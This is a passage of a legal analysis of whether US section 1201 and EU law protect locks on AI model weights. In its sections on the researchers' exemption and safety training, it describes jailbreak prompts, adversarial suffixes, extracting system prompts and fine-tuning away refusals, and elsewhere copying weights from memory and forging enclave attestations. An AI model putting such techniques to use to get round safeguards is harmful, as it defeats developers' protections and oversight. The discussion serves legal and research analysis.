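The simplest way to satisfy section 1201 as it stands is to show that the weights are protected by copyright. This is doubtful for a large base model, for the reasons given in the previous section. It would help if the Copyright Office agreed to register the weights, because the defendant would then generally have to prove that the copyright is invalid. But Lexmark had a registration certificate for its cartridge program, and the majority still found no copyright on the evidence before it.

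A more promising argument concerns the fine-tuned model with weights $W + \Delta W$, where the developer's staff wrote the 1,000 answers used to produce $\Delta W$. Suppose a court accepted copyright in $\Delta W$ but not in $W$. The claim would be very thin in an ordinary infringement suit, but it could cover much more under section 1201, because Congress didn't specify how much of the locked material has to be copyrighted. If one lock covers the merged file, it controls access to both $W$ and $\Delta W$. On Callahan's reading, a person who decrypts the file without permission has violated section 1201, even if he wanted only the base model.

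The Federal Circuit's rule might not be much of an obstacle either. Anyone who posts the merged weights also copies $\Delta W$, so the decryption is clearly connected to infringement. A developer who ships the adapter as a separate file loses this advantage because an attacker can unlock the base model and leave the adapter alone.

All this depends on a court finding human authorship in $\Delta W$, which is not a safe assumption. If a court did find it, even a small copyright would be more useful to the owner of a lock than its size suggests.

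### Adding copyrighted code to the package

A developer who can't claim copyright in any of the weights could encrypt them under a single key with the program that runs the model, which is protected by copyright if the company's engineers wrote it. The developer could then argue that anyone who decrypts the package gains unauthorised access to the program.

*Lexmark* doesn't rule out a claim based on a developer's own encrypted code. The printer program in that case couldn't support a claim because it was readable, and encrypted code isn't. Judge Sutton observed more broadly that Congress had shown no interest in punishing people who defeat locks on consumer goods when the copyrightable content is left unprotected. That observation doesn't cover a developer who encrypts its own code, because the copyrightable content is then protected.

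The code would have to be the right sort, though:

- It needs enough originality to have copyright, so a few lines that load a file probably won't do. Lexmark's 37 bytes are a warning here.
- It can't be freely available elsewhere from the same developer, or a court may decide that the lock leaves the front door open.
- Ordinary open-source software adds little, since its owners have already given everyone permission to read and copy it.

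In his *Lexmark* concurrence, Judge Merritt wrote that companies should not be able to get around the decision by "tweaking the facts", for example by writing a more creative cartridge program or closing off other access to the printer program. He would have required the plaintiff to show that the defendant intended to pirate a copyrighted work. An attacker who wants only the weights and discards the code does not have that intent.

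Merritt's objection is sensible but limited. He was writing only for himself, and he relied on the phrase "for the purpose of", which appears in the bans on trafficking but not in the ban on circumvention itself. His argument would help someone who publishes an unlocking tool more than it would help a licensee who decrypts the package.

The Federal Circuit's burglar alarm analogy fits the bundled package almost exactly, with the weights as the house and the code as a book the developer has left inside so that it can sue anyone who breaks in. A court following *Chamberlain* would ask whether breaking the lock had anything to do with copying the code. The developer could reply that decrypting the package also copies the code, but this argument may fail because a licensee usually has permission to copy the code into memory to run it. *Chamberlain* is not perfectly clear on this point. In a passage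 Callahan quotes, the court wrote that people who use circumvention tools may be liable "whether they infringe or not", which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that section 1201 covers only access related to copyright.

Courts also disagree about what it means to act "without the authority of the copyright owner". Mondaq's *Circumvention Provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act Is Not a New* explains that the Federal Circuit made the plaintiff prove that the *access* was unauthorised. A paying licensee could argue that the developer authorised access to the code by letting the licensee run it. The Federal Circuit also held, in a passage quoted by EFF, that consumers who buy a product have an inherent right to use the software inside it. The Second and Ninth Circuits ask instead whether the owner authorised the person to *break the lock*, so a licensee whose contract forbids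 that has no good argument that it was authorised.

Bundling the weights with copyrighted code gives a developer a reasonable claim against someone who decrypts the whole package in the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The claim is much weaker under *Chamberlain*. It is also fragile in practice, because an attacker may be able to take the weights without touching the code, for instance by copying them from memory after the program loads them. Whether that would still count as breaking the lock on the code is a separate question.

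A licensee who wants to run the weights on independently written software might invoke section 1201(f), the exception for making programs work together. The developer could object that weights are data and not a program, but that would be awkward if it also claims copyright in them as a program. The exception wouldn't excuse a leak, since it covers only what is needed for the programs to work together.

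### Songs and photographs inside the model

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can repeat them almost word for word. A developer might therefore argue that the weights contain copies of songs, articles or books, and that a lock on the weights controls access to those works. The works are copyrighted, but the developer usually doesn't own the copyright.

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model contains the works it learned from. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled on nine German songs whose lyrics OpenAI's models had reproduced in response to simple prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, argued that the models must have stored the lyrics. The court agreed that lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are copies under copyright law.

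The High Court in London reached a different result the same month in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs under British law. The judge held that it was not, because the weights don't store the photographs.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that the model had output particular lyrics, whereas Getty did not contend that the weights held copies of its pictures. Both rulings came from first-instance courts. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and Getty obtained permission to appeal.

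Neither ruling would bind an American court, but one might well agree with the Munich reasoning, because the US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive the work, directly or with the help of a machine. If a model reliably reproduces a song, its weights arguably meet that definition.

Even so, the argument may fail because a lock counts as an access control only if the key or process it requires has the copyright owner's "authority". This requirement was easily met in the World of Warcraft case, because Blizzard owned the game and had installed Warden itself. A songwriter whose lyrics ended up in a model has usually not authorised anything, including the lock and the key. On that reading, the developer's encryption isn't an access control for the lyrics. The developer would have a stronger argument with a licence from the songwriter that covered distributing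 the lyrics in locked form.

Breaking the lock also gives little new access to the songs. An ordinary licensee can already get the lyrics by asking the model, if it will produce them. Someone who decrypts the file sees billions of numbers and still has to run the model to read a line of any song. These facts fit awkwardly with *Lexmark*, where the judges cared whether the lock was what kept the user from the copyrighted material.

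Section 1203 doesn't limit claims to copyright owners, so a developer could argue that it was injured when someone broke the lock, even though a songwriter owned the protected work. But the developer would have to show a violation, which again raises the problem of authority. The songwriter could also give the attacker permission, at least for that song.

Of the available arguments, this one has the most copyrighted material behind it, but developers are the least likely to use it. To win, a developer would have to prove that its own product contains copies of other people's work, and every author suing it over training data would quote the pleadings. If it had no licence for that work, it would in effect be asking a court to stop people from unlocking infringing copies.

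### The leak and the people who download it

In the example of the 1,000 licensees, much depends on what has copyright. One licensee removes the lock and posts an unencrypted copy of the weights, without the program that came with them. In the table, "bundled code" means the developer's own program was encrypted together with the weights. The entries apply if the contract forbids both unlocking and sharing, and nobody has an exemption.

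| Act | Weights have copyright | Only the bundled code has copyright | Nothing in the package has copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee decrypts the package | Violates § 1201(a)(1)(A); breach of contract | Probably violates § 1201(a)(1)(A) in the Ninth Circuit, doubtful under *Chamberlain*; breach of contract | Breach of contract |
| Licensee posts the plain weights | Copyright infringement; breach of contract | Breach of contract | Breach of contract |
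| Outsider publishes a tool made for this lock | Violates § 1201(a)(2) | May violate § 1201(a)(2) | No violation of § 1201 |
| Stranger downloads the plain weights | Copyright infringement, unless a defence such as fair use applies | No violation of § 1201 or copyright | No violation of § 1201 or copyright |

In every column, the licensee has removed encryption that required a key, and the developer did not authorise the removal. The claim in the last column fails only because there is no copyrighted work, and better encryption can't fix that.

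The contract protects a developer less than copyright does, even against the licensee. Callahan observed that damages for breach of contract are generally limited to the actual loss, whereas a court can award up to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of loss. A developer also cannot draft a licence so that every breach counts as infringement, because she held that a breach infringes copyright only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. She gave the example of a licence that lets someone copy a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. Reading them would breach the contract but would not infringe copyright.

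Strangers who download the unlocked file are in an even stronger position, because it has no lock left to circumvent. The House Judiciary Committee compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. By that analogy, someone who is later handed the book hasn't broken into anything. Strangers who know about the break-in are in the same position, because section 1201 doesn't ban receiving or using material that somebody else unlocked.

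This gap hardly matters for films, because copyright covers it. Every download of a pirated film makes another copy, so the studio can sue people it has never dealt with. If weights have no copyright, people who download, fine-tune and repost them infringe none of the developer's rights. The contract doesn't stop them either, because it binds only those who agreed to it and "strangers may do as they please", a line Callahan quotes from an earlier case.

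A stranger who takes part in the leak may still be liable for interfering with a contract. Blizzard also sued MDY on that ground, and Callahan held that the Copyright Act didn't block the claim, though she sent it back for trial. Under the Arizona law in that case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant knew about the contract, intentionally caused someone to break it, and acted improperly. A person who pays a licensee to unlock the weights might meet that test, but someone who comes across the file a week later wouldn't, because they didn't cause the breach.

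Downloaders' liability also depends on which file the leaker posts. If the licensee posts the encrypted package together with the key, each downloader has to decrypt it, and the developer may have a section 1201 claim against all of them if the package contains a protected work. If the download includes the bundled program, copying that program may also infringe copyright. If the leaker posts only the decrypted weights, downloaders face neither problem.

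## What counts as breaking a lock on an AI system

A developer who resolves the copyright problem still has to prove that the defendant circumvented an effective access control. The Register of Copyrights gave the fullest official discussion of what that means for AI in October 2024, when recommending against an exemption for AI researchers. In 2026, two federal judges ruled on a lock that keeps automated programs out of Google's search results. The Register's discussion and the rulings concern services that run on someone else's servers. Locked weights sit on the user's own machine, so the same reasoning doesn't always apply.

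### The researchers' request

Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office to let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models in order to study bias, a request the Office labeled Class 4. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and a group of academics supported the request and broadened it to "trustworthiness" research, which also covers discrimination, sexual imagery, copyright infringement and other unwanted outputs. They complained that AI companies suspend researchers' accounts, cap the number of queries and block some prompts, and they feared that researchers who got around these measures might violate section 1201. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

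The opponents were ACT | The App Association, a coalition filing as Joint Creators II, and DVD CCA and AACS LA, which manage the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected partly to the proposal's breadth, since manufacturers now put AI into disc players and televisions. Their better argument was that the supporters had not identified any lock that researchers needed to break. The companies' terms of service stopped the research, and the Copyright Office has no power to waive those terms.

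The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed. In her recommendation, published by the U.S. Copyright Office, she narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host themselves, because all the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. But an exemption wouldn't help, because a company that controls its own servers can ban a researcher regardless of what section 1201 permits. She also thought the researchers' methods probably weren't circumvention. Granting an exemption might do harm by implying that anyone who used similar methods without one was breaking the law.

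Perlmutter's refusal was therefore fairly good news for researchers who use hosted models, though her reading of the statute doesn't bind the courts. It is less informative about locked weights. She found no evidence that section 1201 had held back anyone studying a model on their own equipment. The academics had submitted a paper explaining that independent testing is concentrated on Meta's models because people can download the weights and have no account to lose. Those weights weren't locked, but if a developer replaced an open-weight release with an encrypted one, the same researchers would face a real lock for the first time.

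### Valid passwords

Perlmutter had no doubt that a login system can be an access control. The user has to supply information to get in, such as a password or an API key (a code that identifies a customer's software to a service), which is what the statute requires of an access control. She added that hacking such a system could violate section 1201.

Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission isn't circumvention. The leading case is *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems v. Berkshire Information Systems* (2004). Berkshire got into I.M.S.'s password-protected web service with a password that I.M.S. had issued to somebody else. The New York court held that Berkshire hadn't circumvented anything, because it had entered a genuine password and the lock had worked as designed. The court reasoned that a person circumvents a measure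 only by defeating it in its "gatekeeping capacity".

Other courts have ruled similarly. In *Dish Network v. World Cable* (2012), the court held that Congress did not intend circumvention to include deceiving somebody to gain access. In *Channel One Russia v. Infomir* (2017), the court distinguished misusing a password from defeating the lock with one's own technology. In *iSpot.tv v. Teyfukova* (2023), a California court required some manipulation of the lock itself, beyond the sharing of a username and password.

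Not all courts follow this rule. In *Actuate v. IBM* (2010), a dispute over access codes for business software, a federal court in Northern California let a section 1201 claim go ahead because it saw no reason in the statute's text to treat passwords differently from other locks. Other district judges don't have to follow that decision.

Perlmutter adopted the majority view, under which a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or borrows a colleague's, may be breaking the terms of service but isn't circumventing the login system.

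### Rate limits and jailbreaks

A rate limit restricts how many queries a user can send in a given period. Perlmutter concluded that it isn't an access control, because it doesn't require the user to supply any information or apply any process, only to stop for a while. Researchers had described two ways around it. One is to wait longer after each error message. That looks more like compliance than evasion, since OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it. The other is to change IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. Here she relied on *Couponcabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a website had blocked all traffic from certain cloud companies. The court rejected the section 1201 claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other companies.

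She divided the safeguards on a model's behaviour into three groups:

- filters that check the user's prompt or the model's answer
- a system prompt, which is hidden text that the provider adds to the conversation to steer the model
- alignment training, which adjusts the weights so that the model is less likely to produce harmful text

In her view, none of these is an access control either, because the user doesn't need a key or any special procedure to get an answer, and an almost endless variety of prompts will get through. The boundary is also blurry. According to one paper in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

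A jailbreak prompt is written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give, for instance by putting a question about malware inside a role-play. Perlmutter saw no sign that the system handles such a prompt differently from any other. The user enters it in the normal way, and it gets past the filters and the training without disabling them. She was slightly less sure about adversarial suffixes, strings of seemingly random text that researchers add to a prompt, but thought they probably didn't count as circumvention either.

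The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. The NTIA thought it would be circumvention for a researcher to trick a model into revealing its system prompt if the developer had trained the model not to reveal it. It supported an exemption partly for that reason.

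The NTIA's example is the strongest available, since a person usually wrote the system prompt and it may well be protected by copyright. But an access control has to let people in when they supply the right information or apply the right process, and a model trained to keep its system prompt secret just tends to refuse, with no authorised way in. Perlmutter's reading seems better, though a judge who felt the trick was dishonest could find words in the statute to support the NTIA.

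In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used crafted prompts to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. The complaint included a section 1201 claim alongside others, such as trade secret claims. No ruling on the section 1201 claim has come to light, so the suit does not yet show whether courts will treat this kind of prompting as circumvention.

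### Two rulings on one lock

PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes SearchGuard, the lock on Google's search results. When a query arrives from an unrecognised source, SearchGuard sends code that requests particular information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing, but a program sending queries in bulk typically can't. SerpApi, a Texas company that sells search results to other businesses, allegedly got round this challenge by disguising its automated queries as human ones and by taking the authorisation one browser had received for solving the challenge and passing it to browsers that hadn't solved it.

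Google sued SerpApi in December 2025. On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of Northern California dismissed the whole complaint. Many pages of search results contain no copyrighted material, so she dismissed that part of the claim for good. Other pages include pictures that Google licenses, but Google hadn't shown that the pictures' owners had authorised SearchGuard. She gave Google 21 days to try again on that part of the claim.

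The judge held that Google had adequately alleged that SerpApi circumvented SearchGuard, but Google still lost because of what lay behind the lock and who had authorised it. In posts collected under Techdirt's *dmca 1201* tag, Mike Masnick welcomed the dismissal, but he went well beyond the judge's decision by arguing that scraping an open website can never violate section 1201, whatever barriers the owner puts up.

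Reddit had sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity in New York a few months before Google sued, over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. Reddit has done much better than Google so far, and the judge let most of its case go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read, but the judge compared it to a face-recognition system that opens a front door for residents and not for other visitors. Reddit also met the requirement that Google had not, because it described its agreements with its users and with Google in enough detail to suggest that the copyright owners had authorised a measure of this kind.

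The judge dismissed Reddit's claim that treated SearchGuard as a copy control, reasoning that it controls who can reach the posts but not what people do with them afterwards. Under the ruling, SerpApi faces a claim for trafficking in a circumvention tool and Perplexity faces one for using it, so a company can't escape section 1201 by paying somebody else to build the tool.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's facts are true, but they are still hard to reconcile with Perlmutter's approach. In *Couponcabin*, leaving another way in was enough to defeat the claim, whereas the New York judge did not think it mattered that anyone with a browser could read the page. Falsely telling a machine that you are human also looks similar to the deception that the court in *Dish Network* held to be outside the statute. One possible distinction is that Berkshire used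 a password I.M.S. had issued, while SerpApi allegedly manufactured false answers. But SerpApi's other method, sharing a genuine authorisation with browsers it had not been issued to, is very close to sharing a password.

### YouTube's rolling cipher

A similar argument arose over YouTube's "rolling cipher," a lock on freely available material. Before YouTube sends a video file, code on its web page must transform a scrambled value in the request. Ordinary browsers do this automatically, but the viewer gets a stream with no button for saving the file. Yout, a website that lets people save YouTube videos, sued the Recording Industry Association of America for a declaration that its service was legal. Yout argued that the cipher keeps nobody out because YouTube gives every visitor the code needed to unscramble the value.

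A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed Yout's suit in September 2022. He held that Yout bypassed the measure because its software altered the value to reach a download that the viewer could not otherwise get. Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, whose decisions also bind the New York court hearing Reddit's case. Whether the 2022 ruling can still be relied on depends on the outcome of that appeal. In September 2025, record companies added a rolling-cipher claim to their suit against Suno, an AI music company, alleging that it had copied songs from YouTube for training.

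*Yout* is the closest of these cases to locked weights, because the user legitimately receives the content in one form and wants it in another. Similarly, a licensee receives a model they can run and might want a file they can keep.

### Getting at the plain weights

If a court has accepted copyright in the weights, the developer's easiest case is against a licensee who finds the decryption key hidden in the program and uses it to write an unencrypted copy to disk. The key is information that the lock requires, and Congress listed decryption as an example of circumvention. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an injunction against publishing DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The programmers who wrote it had learned how to decrypt DVDs by taking apart a licensed player. A key hidden in a licensed copy of a model is in much the same position as one hidden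 in a licensed player.

Copying the weights from memory is harder to classify. The licensee starts the program normally, the program decrypts the weights with a valid key, and the licensee then copies them from memory. Under the reasoning in *I.M.S.*, the lock opened for someone entitled to open it. The distinction in the Reddit case points the same way, since the licensee saves the copy after gaining access. The developer would cite *Yout* to argue that permission to run a model isn't permission to have the file.

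If the licensee wins that argument, the encryption counts only as a copy control, and section 1201 doesn't ban circumventing copy controls. A developer who bundled uncopyrighted weights with copyrighted code might then have only the contract to rely on against a licensee who takes the weights from memory.

Hardware locks would strengthen the developer's legal position as well as its technical one. When the weights stay inside an enclave, the licensee never has access to them in readable form, so no one can argue that the lock had already opened for them. Someone who recovers the weights through a side-channel attack has to "avoid" or "bypass" the enclave, and both words appear in the statute.

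Suppose the attacker instead extracts a signing key from a chip and uses it to forge an attestation, so that the developer's server releases the decryption key to the wrong machine. The signature is valid and the server works as designed, so the attacker could cite *I.M.S.* and *Dish Network* and call this deception rather than circumvention. But it looks more like what SerpApi allegedly did, because the attacker fakes the answer to a technical challenge, using a signature the developer never issued to anybody. The two 2026 rulings therefore help developers here more than they help Google.

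If a licence check depends on a key that only the server holds, a person without a licence has to get past ordinary encryption. If the weights are already readable, the developer has the same problem as in the *Lexmark* case, where the code could be read without passing the check. A licence that lapses while the model is running is harder to classify. A licensee who disables the instruction to wipe the key is fairly described as deactivating a measure, and the Warden software in the World of Warcraft case also kept checking players while they were connected. But a licensee who has only saved a key that the developer gave out can argue that it's a valid credential, used after the licence ended.

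Some developers may want to limit how often a licensee queries the model. Perlmutter's reasoning on rate limits suggests that a daily cap isn't an access control, since it only makes the user wait. But she was considering people who slow down or change their IP address, whereas a licensee who controls the machine could tamper with the counter that enforces the cap. Even then, the developer would have to show that the counter controls access to the weights, which the licensee already has permission to use.

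### When the key leaks

If one of the 1,000 licensees posts the encrypted weights online with a working key and a stranger downloads both, whether the stranger has circumvented anything depends on how far courts extend the rule about valid passwords.

The stranger can argue that the key is genuine, that the lock accepts it, and that on the majority view, using a genuine credential without permission isn't circumvention. This argument is strongest if the stranger types the key into the developer's own program, as Berkshire typed a password into I.M.S.'s website.

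But *I.M.S.* concerned a login page, and the statute is more specific about encrypted works. It forbids decrypting one "without the authority of the copyright owner" and makes no exception for people who have the right key. Because all decryption uses the right key or something equivalent, the ban would cover almost nobody if having the key were a complete defense. A stranger who decrypts the file with independent software is therefore in a weak position, and a court that followed *Actuate* would probably not excuse the first stranger either.

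A developer could rely less on this point by tying each key to a particular chip, so that a leaked key doesn't work on another chip without further tampering. That tampering would be easier to describe as circumvention.

### Safety training in published weights

Perlmutter briefly considered whether fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals could be circumvention, because the academics had cited a study showing that fine-tuning weakens alignment training. She thought a section 1201 claim would face several difficulties. Alignment training doesn't require any key or process from the user. The study also found that people sometimes damage it by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, which makes it difficult to call alignment training an effective lock.

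Anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights already has access to every number in the file. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour but doesn't give them access to anything new. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model is therefore very unlikely to violate section 1201, even if copyright protects the weights and the person intends to do harm. The developer would have to rely on its licence terms or on copyright in the modified version.

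A lock against modification, such as the one Deep-Lock might provide, is a slightly better candidate for an access control because it would require a key. But if people could run the model without the key and needed it only to make changes, the lock would restrict what they do with something they already have. Under the Reddit ruling, it would be a copy control at most. Defeating it yourself would then not violate section 1201, although supplying a tool to defeat it could be trafficking.

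Encrypting a model's weights can indirectly protect its safety training, because a licensee who can't access the weights can't fine-tune them at will. Anti-circumvention law would then apply to breaking the encryption, but not to bypassing the model's refusals with a jailbreak prompt, which leaves the encryption intact.

### Exceptions for people with good reasons

Three of the permanent exceptions in section 1201 could help someone who breaks a lock on weights for a legitimate purpose. Unlike the temporary exemptions, they also allow people to make and share tools in some cases.

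Section 1201(f), the exception for making programs work together, requires a lawful right to use a copy of the locked program and covers only elements that people can't readily find elsewhere. A licensee could use it to learn how a locked model communicates with other software, but could hardly use it to extract the whole model.

Section 1201(g), on encryption research, seems to fit a cryptographer testing a lock on model weights. The research must aim to find flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works, and the circumvention must be necessary for it. Courts also consider the researcher's training, whether the copyright owner received the findings, and how the researcher published them. A researcher who publishes a paper describing the flaw is in a much better position than one who posts the unencrypted weights. The researcher must ask the developer for permission first, but a refusal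 doesn't block the research.

The exception for security testing, section 1201(j), covers testing a computer or network with the authorisation of its owner or operator. A licensee who owns the machine can give that authorisation. But the provision is about flaws in computers, so a developer could argue that it does not cover breaking a lock on a data file.

The temporary exemption for good-faith security research is often more useful. It covers computer programs on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed to the research, and it doesn't require the researcher to ask the copyright owner. If weights count as a computer program, the exemption might cover a university that tests a locked model's encryption on the university's own servers.

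The exemption for security research probably doesn't cover a university that breaks the encryption on a model's weights to find out whether the model is racist. The NTIA asked Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" to include biased or discriminatory outputs. She declined, partly because nobody had asked to expand that exemption and partly because the two kinds of research are different. So the law may give more protection to someone who studies the lock than to someone who studies the model behind it. This distinction hardly mattered for hosted services, because in her view the researchers weren't breaking a lock, but it would matter for locked weights.

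### The rulemaking now under way

Researchers could ask for an exemption that covers locked weights, but the deadline for new petitions in the current round was August 24, 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office published its proposed rule on October 28. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full rulemaking process because opponents raised serious objections. The security-research exemption is among those up for renewal (Gayed, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, 2026).

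The Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped the open questions into ten classes. The classes Gayed lists include captioning, disc playback, removing content-recognition software from smart TVs, two on video games and a broad one on repair. Van der Sar reports in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* that some petitions would let people copy their own discs. None of these is about AI models. The two accounts don't name every class, so there could still be an AI petition, and the notice itself is worth checking before commenting.

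AI comes up in the renewals of two exemptions that let researchers at nonprofit universities break locks on films and books for text and data mining, which means analysing large collections by computer. Replying to the Association of American Publishers, the Office confirmed that these researchers may break locks to compile training data for AI models. This permission is subject to the exemptions' limits and does not give them a right to unlock a model that somebody else has built.

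Supporters of the ten classes must file their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22, with public hearings in the spring. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to come back in this round if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their work. That evidence is hard to produce in advance for locked weights, because few researchers have yet had a locked model on their own machines.

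## What EU and UK law says about locks on weights

Like section 1201, European law protects a lock only if a legal right covers what is locked. It recognises more kinds of right, including a database right that has no American counterpart and needs no human author. Even so, Europe is probably not a better place to defend locked weights, because the database right rewards people for collecting data, whereas training creates it, and because only European developers can hold the right.

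### Article 6 clause by clause

The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) binds member states, so a developer in court would rely on the national laws that implement it. Article 6(1) requires those laws to forbid anyone from circumventing a lock if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. Article 6(2) requires a ban on circumvention tools and services, with three tests similar to the American ones. The ban also covers possessing such a tool for commercial purposes.

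The definition of a lock causes most of the difficulty for weights. Under Article 6(3), a lock must be designed to "prevent or restrict acts" that a rightholder has not authorised. The rightholder must hold copyright, a right related to copyright, or the sui generis database right, which protects substantial investment in a database whether or not the database is original. Related rights belong to performers, broadcasters and the producers of records and films, so they don't fit weights, which leaves copyright and the database right.

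Article 6(1) helps developers because it covers both access controls and copy controls. An American licensee who copies decrypted weights out of memory might benefit from arguing that the encryption is a copy control. Under Article 6(1), that argument doesn't help, though the licensee could still deny having circumvented anything.

Another feature of EU law weakens the legal protection for locked weights. In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), a case about game consoles, the European Court of Justice held that Article 6 protects a copyright owner only against acts that need the owner's permission, namely copying the work, communicating it to the public and distributing copies. This holding is closer to *Chamberlain*, the garage-door case, than to Judge Callahan's reading of section 1201.

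Even when a member state's copyright law allows a use of a work for scientific research, Article 6(4) doesn't let the researcher break a lock to make that use. It requires the state to ensure that rightholders provide the means to make that use, if they haven't done so voluntarily. This duty doesn't apply when a rightholder offers the work to the public online, on agreed terms, for people to access when and where they choose, so it probably wouldn't cover a locked model that anyone can download under a licence. According to the directive's preamble, however, protection for locks should not hinder research into cryptography.

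### A narrower rule for computer programs

Locks on computer programs come under a separate law, the Software Directive (2009/24/EC). Article 7(1)(c) requires remedies against anyone who puts into circulation, or possesses for commercial purposes, any means whose "sole intended purpose" is to help people remove or get round a program's lock without permission. It does not ban circumvention itself.

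The words "sole intended purpose" also exclude many tools from Article 7(1)(c). Programmers use debuggers to inspect what a running program holds in memory. A debugger might be the best tool for copying weights, but it has other uses, so a model developer could hardly invoke the article against the debugger's supplier. The preamble to the 2001 directive also protects means of circumvention needed to study or decompile a program within the limits of the Software Directive.

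Claiming that weights are a computer program is one of the more natural ways for a developer to seek copyright, but in the EU it would move the lock from Article 6 to the weaker rule. In practice, the developer would lose fairly little protection against a licensee who leaks the weights, because saving and posting an unlocked copy of a copyrighted program would infringe copyright anyway. The developer would lose more protection against someone who supplies a general-purpose tool and copies nothing.

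### Numbers that a program holds in memory

EU copyright protects a program, like other works, only if it is the "author's own intellectual creation". Weights run into the same problem with this test as they do in the United States, since no engineer chooses the numbers that training produces. Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Begoña Gonzalez Otero for a similar argument under EU law. Wolters Kluwer's article on weights as databases names Hao-Yun Chen and Peter Slowinski as also doubting that copyright covers weights, and treats function as a harder obstacle than authorship. A weight that does a particular job in a model can only be written as one particular number, and the European Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by technical function isn't original.

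The closest ruling on data of this kind is the European Court of Justice's *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024), usually known as *Sony v. Datel*. Datel sold software for cheating at games on Sony's PlayStation Portable. In the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge*, the software removed the limits on a speed booster and unlocked drivers that players normally had to earn with points. It did this by changing the values of variables that the game had placed in the console's memory and used as it ran, without changing the game's code. Sony argued that players who used the software were altering its program without permission.

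The judges disagreed, holding that the Software Directive protects source code and object code because people can use either to reproduce the program. The directive doesn't protect what the program does or the format of its data files. Nor does it protect the values in memory, so long as nobody can use them to reproduce or recreate the program.

The Datel ruling is bad for developers because weights are also numbers that a program loads into memory and uses as it runs. Developers could reply that Datel changed temporary values that the game produced during play, whereas a weights file is permanent and holds most of what makes the model valuable. Anyone who copies the file can rebuild the model, so perhaps it does allow someone to reproduce the program. But this reply treats the model's behaviour as the program. A person with the weights can reproduce that behaviour, which the directive doesn't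 protect, but can't recover any source code that the developer wrote.

German judges have since shown that the ruling leaves some room for argument. On July 31, 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against Sony in the original case and revived a publisher's suit against the makers of an ad blocker, according to Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?*. A browser builds data structures from a website's code and uses them to work out what to display, and the ad blocker interferes with this process. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined whether those structures contain executable code generated by the publisher's program rather than temporary data.

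A developer could try to extend this theory to weights, which are also the output of a program the developer runs. But the publisher argues that the browser translates code somebody wrote, and training doesn't translate written code into weights. The German judges also haven't accepted the theory yet. Wolters Kluwer's commentary concludes that it remains unclear what counts as a program apart from source code and object code.

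According to the same commentary, *Sony* confirms that a program's "internal structure and organisation" is protected. That might help a developer with an original neural network design, though the judges mentioned structure only in passing, while describing what Datel's software left unchanged. The protection wouldn't cover the weights, because many different sets of weights fit the same design.

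*Sony* does not rule out copyright in weights as a work other than a computer program. The European Commission asked the judges to consider the 2001 directive as well, and they refused because the German court had not raised it. A developer would prefer this kind of protection because Article 6 of that directive would then apply in full, but the weights would still have to be an author's own intellectual creation.

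### Whether weights are a database

The database right avoids the authorship problem. It comes from a 1996 directive (96/9/EC) and lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of it. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, and re-utilisation means making them available to the public. If weights qualified, a developer could sue strangers who downloaded a leaked copy.

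Wolters Kluwer's article makes the fullest case that weights qualify. Franceschelli and colleagues also call the idea arguable, describing weights as a collection of numbers that anyone can retrieve independently.

A database must consist of independent materials, arranged systematically or methodically and "individually accessible". Weights are individually accessible, since each has an address in the file, such as a layer, row and column, and a short program can fetch it. They are also arranged methodically, because the model runs correctly only if each number is in the right place.

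Independence is much harder to show. In *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), the European Court of Justice called materials independent if people can separate them without affecting their value, including their value as information. The case concerned lists of football matches, where the date, time and teams of one match are useful to a fan who never sees the rest of the list. A film, by contrast, isn't a database of its frames. Someone who retrieves a single weight, such as 0.0173, learns nothing they can use.

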